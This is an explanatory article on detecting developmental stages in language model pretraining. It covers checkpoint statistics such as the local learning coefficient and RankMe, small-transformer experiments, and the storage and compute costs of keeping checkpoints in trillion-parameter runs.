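# Detecting developmental stages in large language model pretraining: what checkpoint statistics cost and show at scale

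## What developmental stages are and why scale makes them hard to detect

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers make one mainly by pretraining, in which the network processes a very large collection of web pages, books and code while an algorithm adjusts the network's weights (its internal numbers, also called parameters) to improve the predictions. The largest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of weights. Researchers have found that much smaller networks learn in developmental stages, which can be located by saving copies of the weights during training and computing statistics on the copies. It is much less clear whether this method works for the largest models.

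### Pretraining and checkpoints

A program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss measures how badly it did:

loss = average over positions of −log p(true next token | preceding tokens)

The loss at a position is log 8, or about 2.08, if the model gave the true token a probability of 1/8, and zero if that probability was 1.

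Training repeats one step many times. A forward-backward pass over a batch of sequences computes the loss on that batch and its gradient, the direction of weight change that would raise the loss fastest. The optimizer then moves the weights in roughly the opposite direction, by an amount that depends on the learning rate, which follows a schedule. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026), for example, uses batches of 256 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about half a million tokens per batch. The learning rate rises from zero over the first 100 steps, stays constant, and falls to a tenth of its maximum over the last 10% of training.

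A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment of training. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) uses checkpoints saved after 100, 350 and 1,250 steps, and so on up to step 30,800. They are closer together at first because behaviour changes fastest early in training, and saving one at every step would take too much storage. To resume training exactly, developers also need the optimizer's stored values, which together with the weights make up the full training state.

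Some developers publish a series of checkpoints, called a checkpoint suite. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) saves a checkpoint at least every 1,000 steps and has released 267 for a single model in its OLMo family, according to *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026). Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models train, said in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* that companies rarely share intermediate checkpoints, and that seeing more than one training run of a large model is even rarer.

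### Three meanings of "stage"

A developmental stage is a stretch of training in which one kind of change dominates, and a stage boundary is the step or token count at which another kind starts to dominate. Researchers use "stage" to refer to the shape of a curve, a change in the model's internal mechanism, or a change in the geometry of the loss, and these need not coincide.

Most reports of stages start from an S-shaped curve, in which a metric plotted against training time is flat, then steep, then flat again. The best-known case is in-context learning, the use of earlier text in a passage to predict later text. Olsson and colleagues scored it as the loss at the 500th token of a passage minus the loss at the 50th. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, reports that this score changed abruptly between roughly 2.5 and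 5 billion tokens of training, while the overall loss showed only a small bump.

However, an S-shaped curve is weak evidence of anything deeper. A model whose output is the product of two weights, a and b, and whose target is 1 can have the loss ½(1 − ab)². If both weights start at the same small positive value, gradient descent in small steps makes the output u = ab follow du/dt = 2u(1 − u), the equation of the logistic S-curve. The output stays near zero, rises quickly and then levels off, even though the model multiplies the same two weights throughout.

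A stronger claim is that the mechanism has changed, meaning that the model now computes its answer in a different way. Grokking shows that this can happen while accuracy on new examples stays flat. A small network trained on modular arithmetic memorises its training examples early, but for a long time it does no better than chance on new ones. Then its accuracy on new examples jumps. Nanda and colleagues analysed such networks and found that the general algorithm had developed gradually during the plateau. Barez and colleagues point out that the components that carry out an algorithm can also change while the algorithm, and hence the behaviour, stays the same.

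The geometric meaning of a stage comes from picturing the loss as a landscape, with one horizontal axis for each weight and the loss as height. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) track how degenerate the landscape is around the current weights, meaning how many ways the weights can change without changing the loss. They place a stage boundary wherever this measure briefly levels off. In a language model of about 3 million parameters, they found five stages this way and matched four of them to changes in behaviour or mechanism. A geometric boundary is therefore a good reason to look for a change in mechanism, but it does not prove that one occurred.

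### What researchers compute from a checkpoint

A checkpoint statistic is any number that researchers compute from a checkpoint to follow training. Most also require probe data, a set of text that stays the same across checkpoints.

The checkpoint statistic that takes the least compute is the loss on chosen text. The average loss is a poor guide to stages, since a model may learn many skills abruptly but at different times, so that the average falls smoothly. Researchers therefore split the loss by subject, by position in the passage, or by individual token.

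Behavioural tests measure what the model can do. Some are closely related to the loss. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, the model passes an item if it assigns the grammatical sentence of a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. Others resemble exams, and *ZGCM-1* (2026) tested saved checkpoints on a fixed suite of questions on knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and coding. The scoring rule can make a steady improvement look like a leap. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If accuracy per token rises from 80% to 95%, the share of correct answers rises from about 11% to 60%.

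Activation and weight statistics describe a model's internal state without testing its abilities. Activations are the intermediate values a network computes as it processes text. A common statistic is their effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions over which they spread. *Logic Before Language* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues used one such measure, RankMe, to distinguish a warm-up phase, a phase in which the representations spread out, and a phase in which they compress. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Developers of these models also count how many tokens each expert receives. When developers log such statistics during a training run, they become part of the run's telemetry. These statistics are hard to interpret, since a change in effective rank does not by itself show what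 the model has learned.

Curvature statistics come from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. At a minimum, moving the weights a small distance s along one of the Hessian's eigenvectors raises the loss by about ½hs², where h is the corresponding eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue, called the Hessian sharpness, corresponds to the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A model with a trillion weights has a Hessian with 10²⁴ entries, too many to store, but researchers can find the largest eigenvalue by multiplying the Hessian by vectors. Each multiplication takes about as much compute as a few gradient computations.

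Degeneracy statistics measure properties that curvature doesn't. The main one is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) introduced in *The Local Learning Coefficient* as a measure of a network's complexity.

### Bowls, valleys and the local learning coefficient

If a model has only two weights, w₁ and w₂, each between −1 and 1, its possible weights form a square, and we can measure how much of that square has a loss below some small tolerance ε.

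If the loss is a bowl, w₁² + w₂², the weights within the tolerance ε fill a disc of radius √ε and area πε. If the loss is a valley, w₁², then w₂ has no effect, and the weights within the tolerance fill a strip 2√ε wide and 2 long, with an area of 4√ε. Tightening the tolerance a hundredfold shrinks the low-loss area by a factor of 100 in the bowl but only by a factor of 10 in the valley.

For a small tolerance ε, the volume of low-loss weights behaves like ε to the power LLC (with an extra logarithmic factor in some cases), so the bowl has an LLC of 1 and the valley an LLC of ½. With d weights, a bowl that curves in every direction has an LLC of d/2, and each unused direction lowers the LLC by ½. Lau and colleagues also interpret the LLC as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when the tolerance halves. This is one bit in the bowl and half a bit in the valley, which is why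 a lower LLC means a simpler model.

The local learning coefficient (LLC) does not measure curvature. At the origin, the loss 100w₁² + 100w₂² has a hundred times the Hessian sharpness of w₁² + w₂², but both have an LLC of 1. Two losses can also have the same Hessian but different LLCs. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) illustrates degeneracy with the loss w₁²w₂⁴, whose LLC at the origin is ¼. The loss w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ has an LLC of ½ there, although every second derivative of both losses is zero at that point.

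Singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's branch of Bayesian statistics, gives a reason to expect stages in this quantity. With n data points, Bayesian inference concentrates, to a first approximation, on the region of weights where n × loss + LLC × log n is smallest. If one region has a loss 0.01 lower than another but an LLC 10 higher, inference favors the simpler region when there is little data. The two terms balance at about 9,100 data points, and beyond that inference favors the more complex and more accurate region. Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, though, and Hoogland and colleagues treat the parallel as an analogy that motivates their method. The formula also doesn't explain why the LLC sometimes fell during training in their experiments, since the textbook switch only raises it.

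Researchers can't compute the volume directly in practice, so they estimate the LLC by noisy gradient sampling around the checkpoint (stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, SGLD). Strictly, the definition applies only at a minimum of the loss, and a checkpoint in mid-training is not at a minimum.

### Why look for stages in large runs

One reason to study development is to explain a model's abilities. If a structure in the model is responsible for an ability, the two should appear together during training, and Saphra argues that checking for this can be more precise than studying the finished model alone. Her example is neurons in image classifiers that respond to only one class, which look essential in the finished network, but performance improved when researchers stopped them from forming. Kendiukhov (2025) argues in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*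 that watching development would also let developers intervene before an unsafe tendency forms. This is still mostly a hope, as Barez and colleagues found no published system that monitors a large run and intervenes in it from start to finish.

Developers have a more immediate reason: to catch faults while they can still fix them. *No Second Run* (2026) describes a pilot run for a 30-billion-parameter model in which two layers developed a large and persistent imbalance in how many tokens each expert received, while the average over all layers stayed in its normal range. This supports structural monitoring, which means tracking a model's internal organization as well as its loss and benchmark scores. It does not show that stages are the right thing to monitor, because the fault was an engineering problem and did not involve a stage boundary.

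Developers could also use stage boundaries to decide when to test a model for dangerous abilities. If an ability can appear within a short stretch of training, a test at an earlier checkpoint gives little assurance about a later one, so a sign that something inside the model has just changed would be useful. But nearly all the evidence for such warnings is retrospective. Researchers identify the mechanism in the finished model and then trace it back through the checkpoints. Barez and colleagues stress this limitation, and they know of no case in which someone used the LLC to predict a transition before it occurred.

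### The example run

The cost of all this depends on the size of the run. The cost arithmetic in the sections that follow uses one hypothetical example.

| Quantity | Example run |
|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 trillion |
| Parameters active for each token | 50 billion |
| Training text | 20 trillion tokens |
| Saved checkpoints | 1,000 |
| Text between checkpoints, if evenly spaced | 20 billion tokens |
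| Weights in one checkpoint, at 2 bytes each | 2 terabytes |

These numbers are realistic. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes Ling-1T, a model with a trillion parameters that uses 51 billion of them for each token and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. Its batches held 18,144 sequences, or about 74 million tokens at a context length of 4,096. With batches of that size, the example run would take about 270,000 steps and save a checkpoint every 270 steps.

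### What gets harder with scale

The first difficulty is storage. The weights alone of 1,000 checkpoints take up 2 petabytes, and the full training states take up several times that. Even 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints may be too far apart. The jump in in-context learning between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens would be over before the example run saved its first one. With its large batches, that run reaches 5 billion tokens in fewer than 70 steps, so the jump would probably come at a different token count, but nobody could know in advance where to save checkpoints more often.

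Public checkpoints can start too late to show when a stage begins. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) tests OLMo-2 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters during pretraining on questions that compare two entities. The models' answers depend first on how often the entities appear in text, then on their order in the question, and only in the two larger models on the correct comparison. The frequency phase probably starts before the first public checkpoint, which is several billion tokens into training.

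Checkpoint statistics also require computation. A forward-backward pass over probe data takes about as much computation per token as training does, so in the example run, a statistic that processes a billion tokens at each of the 1,000 checkpoints adds a trillion tokens, or 5% of the training computation. Computing a loss on 10 million tokens is negligible by comparison, but estimating the LLC is not. Hoogland and colleagues took 4,000 sampling steps at every checkpoint of their small language model. Even telemetry, which needs no extra passes, can take significant time when thousands of processors must combine their numbers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that collecting metrics on about 6,000 GPUs took around 15 seconds per step until the developers rebuilt the system, which cut the time to about one second.

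Choosing probe data becomes harder as the training data broadens. The LLC depends on the data distribution as well as the weights, so the same checkpoint has different values on code and prose. A small experiment may use a single kind of text, but the model in *No Second Run* trained on 1,053 subsets of data, and a change that affects only one subset can easily disappear in an average over all of them.

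Noise also makes stages harder to detect. Estimates vary with the batch and with the sampler's random numbers, and a large model probably changes in many ways at once. Hoogland and colleagues expect the changes in larger models to be more gradual. The training schedule can also cause changes. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* compared the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) in 30 OLMo checkpoints and found a general trend but inconsistent values in the main phase of pretraining. The signal was clearer in midtraining, a shorter second phase that uses a more selective mixture of data. But the learning rate falls to zero in that phase, which may explain the clearer signal as much as the new data does.

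Having only one training run is the obstacle that money is least likely to remove. Hoogland and colleagues could retrain their small models with different random seeds and check that similar stages appeared. A frontier run takes months and hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours, and most projects can afford only one. If a statistic's curve bends at 6 trillion tokens, the developers cannot rerun the training to see whether it bends there again. They can restart from a saved training state and repeat a short stretch with the data in a different order. This would test whether the bend depends on data order, but not whether a model trained from a different initialization would have reached it.

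## Small-model experiments with densely saved checkpoints

The clearest evidence for developmental stages comes from the small language model that Hoogland and colleagues studied. Researchers looking for stages in larger models mostly try to copy their procedure.

### A two-layer language model

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which process text in layers. Each layer has attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current position, and usually a feed-forward block, which transforms each position separately. Hoogland and colleagues left out the feed-forward blocks. Their main model has two layers of eight heads, 3.36 million weights and a vocabulary of only 5,000 tokens. They chose this design because Olsson and colleagues had already worked out how such models learn from context.

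Training ran for 50,000 steps on batches of 100 passages of 1,024 tokens, or about 5 billion tokens, and took around six hours on one GPU. The learning rate stayed constant, so the schedule cannot explain any bend in the curves. The program saved a checkpoint every 10 steps, 5,000 in all, though most of the analysis uses one in ten. The LLC curve divided the run into five stages.

| Stage | Last step | Tokens seen by then | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What the model learned |
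|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | 0.09 billion | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which token tends to follow which (bigrams) |
| LM2 | 6,500 | 0.67 billion | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common longer sequences (multigrams); use of position |
| LM3 | 8,500 | 0.87 billion | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 17,000 | 1.7 billion | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
| LM5 | 50,000 | 5.1 billion | −0.34 | +1.77 | Not determined |

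LM3 accounts for only 4% of the total fall in loss. It stands out because the LLC went down during it.

### Estimating the LLC at each checkpoint

The sampler (SGLD) starts from the saved weights. Each step moves the weights down the gradient of the loss on one batch, pulls them part of the way back toward the checkpoint, and adds random noise. The estimate comes from how much this raises the loss:

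estimated LLC = nβ × (average loss during sampling − loss at the checkpoint)

The factor nβ sets how strongly the sampler avoids high loss. Hoogland and colleagues set it to m / log m, which is about 21.7 for their batch size m of 100. The increase of 26.4 during LM1 therefore means that sampling raised the loss by about 1.2 more at the end of the stage than at its start.

A simple case shows why this formula works. Ignoring the pull toward the checkpoint, the sampler visits weights with probability proportional to exp(−nβ × loss). If the loss along some direction is aw², its average under this distribution is 1/(2nβ), however large a is. Multiplying by nβ gives a contribution of ½. By the same calculation, a direction with loss aw⁴ contributes ¼, and an unused direction contributes nothing. The volume definition of the LLC gives the same values.

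The estimate depends on the sampler's settings, which Hoogland and colleagues found by trial. They describe the tuning for a second, smaller model, where they ran a grid of settings on the final checkpoint and then tried the best ones on earlier checkpoints, because a sampler that behaves well at the end of training can diverge near the beginning. A plot of the running estimate against the number of sampling steps shows the usual failures. If the gradient term is too large, the estimate explodes. If the steps are too small, the estimate is still drifting when the chain ends. If the pull toward the checkpoint is too weak, the chain moves to weights with a lower loss than the checkpoint's. With a strong enough pull, the estimates were stable throughout training. Nobody has yet explained why they were stable even though the checkpoints were not at minima of the loss.

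For the language model, they ran 20 chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint, using the same batches and random noise every time to smooth the curve. This took about 200 GPU-hours, more than 30 times as long as the training. For the repeat runs, they used fewer chains, which cut the time to about 2 hours per run on Google's TPU chips, compared with 1.5 hours for training.

### Placing the boundaries

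The LLC curve is still noisy, so Hoogland and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to it, a statistical method for drawing a smooth curve through scattered points. They then computed the slope of the smooth curve against the logarithm of the training step, since the LLC changes more slowly as training goes on. They placed a stage boundary at each step where this slope was zero. Where the curve flattened and then kept rising without the slope quite reaching zero, they accepted a step as a boundary if the slope was below a chosen tolerance and the curve was flatter there than at neighbouring steps.

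The stage boundaries depend on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the use of plain or logarithmic time, and the tolerance. Once these are fixed, a program can find the boundaries without further judgement, but other choices could give a different number of stages. For example, LM5 might divide further, but Hoogland and colleagues draw no conclusion because the estimates are noisy late in training. Because the smoothing uses checkpoints on both sides of a boundary, the method can place the boundary only after training has passed it.

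They repeated the experiment with five random seeds, which changed the initial weights and the order of the batches. LM1 to LM4 appeared in all five runs, but LM5 split into two stages in three of them. The second setting was a transformer with about 52,000 weights that learned to solve small regression problems from examples in its input. They saved 190 checkpoints, half evenly spaced and half concentrated early in training, and found the same five stages with all five seeds. The early boundaries are therefore not specific to one run, but because the runs shared an architecture, data and learning rate, they don't establish whether the boundaries would appear under other conditions.

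### Checking the stages against behaviour and structure

The LLC curve does not show what the model learned, so Hoogland and colleagues also tracked metrics that don't use it. For LM1, they compared the model's predictions with how often one token follows another in the training text, and the match was closest near step 900. During LM2, the model became much better at completing common three- and four-token sequences, relative to its loss at the same position in ordinary text. Removing the model's information about position barely affected its predictions before step 900 but made them worse afterwards.

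LM3 and LM4 correspond to the formation of the induction circuit, which lets a model repeat a sequence from earlier in the passage. For example, this model splits the name "Dursley" into the tokens D, urs and ley. After the name has appeared once, a model with the circuit can predict urs the next time D appears. A previous-token head in the first layer records at each position which token came before. An induction head in the second layer uses these records to find the token that followed the earlier D.

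They tracked the circuit by giving the model random token sequences and measuring how strongly each head attended to the relevant position. These attention scores rose during LM3 and LM4 for two previous-token heads, and during LM4 for two induction heads. The in-context learning score also improved during LM4.

The match is best for LM1 and LM4. LM2 lasts 5,600 steps, so a change could easily fall inside it by chance. The heads that later formed the circuit also began reading from each other's outputs during LM2, before their attention measurably changed, so the circuit started forming earlier than the stage boundaries suggest. Nobody has explained why the LLC fell in LM3.

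A one-layer version of the model gives another reason for caution. Both models reached their best bigram scores and began to use position at step 900, but that step was the second LLC boundary in the one-layer model and the first in the two-layer model. The one-layer model's LLC fell between steps 400 and 900, and Hoogland and colleagues did not investigate why.

The regression model provides the strongest evidence for using the LLC rather than the loss. In its third and fourth stages, from step 40,000 to step 320,000, the loss fell by only 0.12 while the LLC fell by about 56. Over the same period, many of the weights that rescale the model's activations shrank to nearly zero, and the model became worse at problems with unusually large inputs. Statistics from the Hessian revealed only one of this model's four stage boundaries.

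These results are evidence that the LLC and the model's structure change together, but they don't show whether one causes the other. An earlier version of the paper had "drives" in its title. The version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025 is titled *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, and in it Hoogland and colleagues leave the causal question to future work.

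### Susceptibilities over the same stages

One number for the whole model cannot show which part of it changed. Researchers can restrict the LLC to some of the weights or to chosen data, and Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, took this idea further with a statistic called a susceptibility. It relates one attention head to one token in its context:

susceptibility = −Cov(rise in overall loss, loss on the token − overall loss)

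Here Cov is the covariance over random changes to the weights near the checkpoint, and the first term counts only changes to that head. A negative value means that changes to the head that raise the overall loss tend to raise the loss on this token even more, which suggests that the head helps predict the token. A positive value suggests that the head makes the token harder to predict.

They used the same two-layer model, whose 16 heads give 16 numbers for each token. They computed these for 260,000 tokens from 13 kinds of text and plotted them with UMAP, a method that puts similar lists of numbers close together. At step 900, one direction accounted for 98.8% of the variation, so tokens differed almost only in how positive or negative their numbers were across the heads as a group. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, roughly LM4, the tokens that an induction circuit can predict moved away from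 the rest, and the second-largest direction's share of their variation rose from 2.3% to 6.4%. The attention scores also indicate that the circuit formed in this period.

The maps also showed an unexpected structure, which Wang and colleagues named the "spacing fin". Spaces and line breaks that follow other spaces formed a separate group, arranged by how many came before, which suggests that the model counts them. Wang and colleagues don't know how the counting works, and they think the fin is more prominent because their tokenizer often leaves spaces as separate tokens. After step 17,500 the fin joined another part of the map. That hints at some reorganization during LM5, but UMAP can distort distances, and they did not claim to have found what happens in that stage.

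Four runs with different seeds ended with similar maps, including a spacing fin, even though different heads formed the induction circuit in each. The maps developed less similarly, as the fin separated from the other tokens and later rejoined them in only two of the four runs. Wang and colleagues also took their stage boundaries from the LLC, so their study adds detail about what happened in the stages but does not independently confirm when they began and ended.

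### Which measures move before a capability appears

Stage boundaries would be more useful to developers if they appeared before a new capability did. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) looked for early signs of new capabilities in transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million weights. Each was trained on eight tasks, from copying digits to multiplication, at three levels of difficulty. Billa counted a task as learned once accuracy reached 50% and stayed there for three checkpoints in a row. Checkpoints were saved every 100 steps until step 10,000, every 500 until step 50,000, and every 2,000 after that.

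The main statistic was RankMe, a form of effective rank. Billa took the final layer's activations on 200 examples of a task and computed their singular values, which measure how far the activations spread in each independent direction. If pᵢ is the share of the i-th singular value in the total, then:

RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Two equally large directions give a RankMe of 2. On every task and at every size, RankMe fell sharply within the first 200 to 1,000 steps and then recovered. The models learned addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication later. At the middle level of difficulty, RankMe reached its low point before the models learned each of these three tasks, at all six sizes. The models learned the easy tasks while RankMe was falling, so there was no gap to measure.

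Billa compared RankMe with four other measures, but only in the smallest model, on the eight combinations of hard task and difficulty level that it learned.

| Measure | Changed before the task was learned | Seconds per checkpoint | Behaviour of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| RankMe | 8 of 8 | 1 | Clear fall and recovery |
| Hessian sharpness | 8 of 8 | 1 | Large swings between neighbouring checkpoints |
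| Rank of the gradient covariance | 8 of 8 | 6 | Noisy |
| Effective rank of per-example gradients | 3 of 8 | 85 | Usually too late |
| LLC | No distinct event | 11 | Peak near step 400, then steady decline |

RankMe's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. Its low point comes at the start of training for every task, and Billa's hard tasks are the ones that the models took thousands of steps to learn, so the way Billa sorted the tasks nearly guarantees that the low point comes before learning. The gap between the two also varies widely. The smallest model learned the hardest modular arithmetic at step 16,000, and the next size up learned the hardest multiplication at step 54,000, after a similar early fall in RankMe. Among the hard tasks, the depth of the low point did not predict which one a model would learn first.

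The comparison with the LLC is not quite fair either. Billa counted RankMe's low point as an event but did not count the LLC's peak near step 400, which Hoogland and colleagues' rule would make a stage boundary. Billa also used 500 sampling steps per checkpoint to estimate the LLC, while Hoogland and colleagues used 4,000 for their language model.

Billa then computed RankMe for Pythia, a family of openly released language models, at 160 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. RankMe again fell early, but none of the seven standard benchmarks showed it changing before the models' abilities did. After screening seven more, Billa selected a logical deduction test on which the largest model scored zero until step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at step 143,000. RankMe had fallen and recovered by step 1,000, about 49,000 steps before the ability emerged. This result comes from one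 task, selected because the model learned it late. Developers also cannot use a signal from the first thousand steps of a run to decide when to test for an ability.

### What a frontier run lacks

The first advantage of these experiments was that their checkpoints needed little storage. At 4 bytes per weight, a checkpoint of the two-layer model takes up about 13 megabytes, and all 5,000 fit in 67 gigabytes. The same number from the example run would take up 10 petabytes for the weights alone. Whether the 1,000 checkpoints planned for that run would be enough depends on whether a stage lasts for a similar number of training steps or a similar number of tokens across models. A stage with as many steps as LM3 would span about seven checkpoints, but one with as many tokens would take up only a hundredth of the interval between two checkpoints.

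Repeat runs were also cheap, and without them Hoogland and colleagues could not have known which stage boundaries were stable.

They also knew what to look for, because Olsson and colleagues had already described the induction circuit in models of the same design. Nobody has a comparable description of everything that a frontier model learns. A plateau in a frontier model's LLC curve could easily mark a boundary like the start of LM5, where no known change explains what follows.

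Finally, they could calibrate the sampler by trial and error on a finished model. A team monitoring a run in progress has no final checkpoint, so it would have to choose settings early. If those settings failed later, changing them would shift the LLC curve and could create a false stage boundary.

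## Saving checkpoints: spacing, storage and compression

Developers of large models save many checkpoints so they can recover from hardware failures, but they usually delete most of them. A team looking for developmental stages has to decide which checkpoints to keep, how far apart they should be and in what form to store them.

### Why developers save checkpoints and delete them

Large runs crash often. In *BitSnap*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) report two machine crashes a day for OPT, a 175-billion-parameter model trained on 992 GPUs, and eight a day for Llama 3.1, which trained for 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs. After a crash, the run restarts from its last checkpoint and repeats all the training done since.

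Frequent saving reduces the repeated work, but each save can also interrupt training. Suppose a save stops the run for δ seconds, the run saves every T seconds, and a crash comes every M seconds on average. A crash wipes out half an interval on average, so the share of time lost is:

δ/T + T/(2M)

The share of time lost is smallest when the interval between checkpoints is T = √(2δM), where δ is how long each save stops the run and M is the average time between crashes. With a one-minute stop and a crash every 12 hours, as in OPT's training, the best interval is 38 minutes, and the run loses about 5% of its time. If the stop lasts only one second, the best interval is five minutes and the loss falls below 1%.

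An old checkpoint is little use for recovery once a newer one is safely on disk. During training of *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a small Tamil language model, one program copied the newest checkpoint off the rented machine about every two hours, while another archived a copy only every 10,000 steps. *TierCheck* (2026) describes a system that spreads checkpoints over several tiers of storage and reclaims space automatically.

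Analysis requires the checkpoints that these systems delete, but only part of each one. Most of the full training state is the optimizer's stored values. Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes checkpoints that store the weight and both averages at 4 bytes each, or 12 bytes per parameter. For a model with 166.7 billion parameters, that came to 1,863 GiB, about 2 terabytes. Systems that also save a 16-bit copy of the weights use 14 bytes per parameter.

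The weights alone take 2 bytes per parameter in BF16, a 16-bit number format. They are enough to measure losses, effective rank and the LLC, and to run behavioural tests. Statistics that depend on the optimizer's next update and experiments that restart the run need the full training state. A sensible archive would therefore hold many weights-only checkpoints and a few full ones.

### What it costs to keep them

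The table gives the storage for the example run, at an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month.

| What the developers keep | Bytes per parameter | One checkpoint | 1,000 checkpoints | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in BF16 | 2 | 2 TB | 2 PB | $40,000 |
| Full training state | 12 | 12 TB | 12 PB | $240,000 |
| Full training state plus BF16 copy | 14 | 14 TB | 14 PB | $280,000 |

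Training needs roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, which comes to 6 × 10²⁴ operations for the example run. A GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would need about 4.2 million hours. *Agaram 2.5B* reports a list price of $31.92 an hour for a machine with eight H100 GPUs in October 2026, or $3.99 per GPU. At that price, the training computation would cost about $17 million, and keeping the weights of all 1,000 checkpoints for a year would add about 3%.

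This comparison is rough because large developers pay different prices and the $17 million leaves out staff, failed runs and smaller experiments. But storage would have to cost several times more to be a good reason to delete the weights. Keeping every full training state for a year would cost about $3 million, which is harder to justify.

Academic groups face a tighter limit, because they often want to keep many runs. Srinivasan Ashok (2026) calculates in *ULPack* that saving a checkpoint of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, every 1,000 steps would take about 30 TiB for a single run of 93,000 steps.

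### Saving without stopping the run

Peng and colleagues estimate that writing GPT-3's full state of 2.3 terabytes through one drive at 3,500 megabytes per second would take about 11 minutes. Large runs avoid this delay by splitting the state into shards, so that each machine writes its own part. If the example run used 2,000 GPUs in 250 machines, it would last about 87 days. Each machine would hold about 56 gigabytes of a 14-terabyte state, which a local drive could write in 16 seconds at the same speed. Shared storage is the likelier bottleneck, since saving 14 terabytes every five minutes requires 47 gigabytes per second across the cluster.

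Asynchronous saving removes most of the remaining pause. The GPUs copy their shards into the main memory of their host machines, which is much faster than writing to disk, and training continues while a separate process writes the copy to storage. The optimizer must not change a weight that the system is still reading, or the copy would be inconsistent. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a "mutation fence" that delays the update until the transfer finishes. Beam's developers used this system to save a full pretraining checkpoint of 7.7 terabytes every 250 steps, with negligible overhead.

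*DataStates-LLM* (2026) addresses saving in large runs, where each GPU holds many separate shards. If the system handles the shards one after another, asynchronous saving can be slower than stopping the run to save. Copying all the shards to memory first avoids this, and the next step can start before the copying finishes.

In *Cosmos 3* (2026), asynchronous saving shortened training by 4% for the smaller of two models and 9% for the larger, compared with stopping every 30 minutes to save. These reductions correspond to stops of roughly one and three minutes. *ByteCheckpoint* (2024) reports stops up to 161.5 times shorter than with earlier systems. *TierCheck* cut the overhead of saving by 63% to 83%, though its tests used only 16 GPUs.

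Exporting the weights for analysis can take longer than saving the full state. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning run that saved 923 gigabytes of training state to local drives in about 71 seconds. Training then waited another 236 seconds while the run exported about 225 gigabytes of BF16 weights. If each of the example run's 1,000 exports stopped training for 236 seconds, the run would lose about 3% of its time. At the GPU price above, the lost time would cost half a million dollars, slightly more than storing the exported weights for a year.

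A team can avoid this overhead by having a separate machine extract the weights from a recovery checkpoint before the system deletes it. If the example run saved a recovery checkpoint every 38 minutes, it would produce about 3,300 of them, so keeping about one in three would provide its 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints.

Analysts also have to load the checkpoints they keep. The example model's weights fill at least 25 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. An analysis team will probably have far fewer GPUs than the training run did, so the saved shards must load onto a different arrangement of machines. In *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026), the system saves each shard with its position in the full weight matrix, so it can divide the matrix differently when it loads the checkpoint. Olmo-core's checkpoints also don't depend on the original layout.

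### How far apart are the released checkpoints?

Published checkpoint suites differ widely in spacing. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared them in *Learning to Read Out* because they wanted to follow how the last weight matrix, which turns internal states into predictions, develops early in training. They chose Pythia, whose models each have 154 checkpoints: the untrained model, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000. Each step covers 2.1 million tokens.

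The last column of the table shows how many released checkpoints would fall within a transition lasting from 128 million to 4 billion tokens.

| Suite | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Spacing in tokens | Checkpoints inside the transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14 million to 12 billion | 300 billion | Doubling at first, then 2.1 billion | 5 |
| OLMo-2 1B, early-training release | 1 billion | First 76 billion | 2.1 billion | 1 |
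| OLMo-2 7B | 7 billion | 3.9 trillion | As close as 4.2 billion, with some earlier ones | At least 5 |
| LLM360 Amber | 6.7 billion | 1.25 trillion | 3.5 billion | About 1 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 7 billion | 5.9 trillion | About 4.2 billion | 0 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 8.4 billion or more | 0 |
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 11 trillion | 94.4 billion | 0 |
| Apertus-8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | About 210 billion | 0 |

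Pythia has five checkpoints within the transition, at steps 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,000, and a sixth just after it ends, at step 2,000. OLMo-2 7B also has at least five within the transition, but they are less useful. The checkpoints He and colleagues used include step 150, at about 0.6 billion tokens, and steps 600, 700, 850 and 900, which all fall between 2.5 and 3.8 billion. With these, an analyst could see how the transition ended but not much of how it began.

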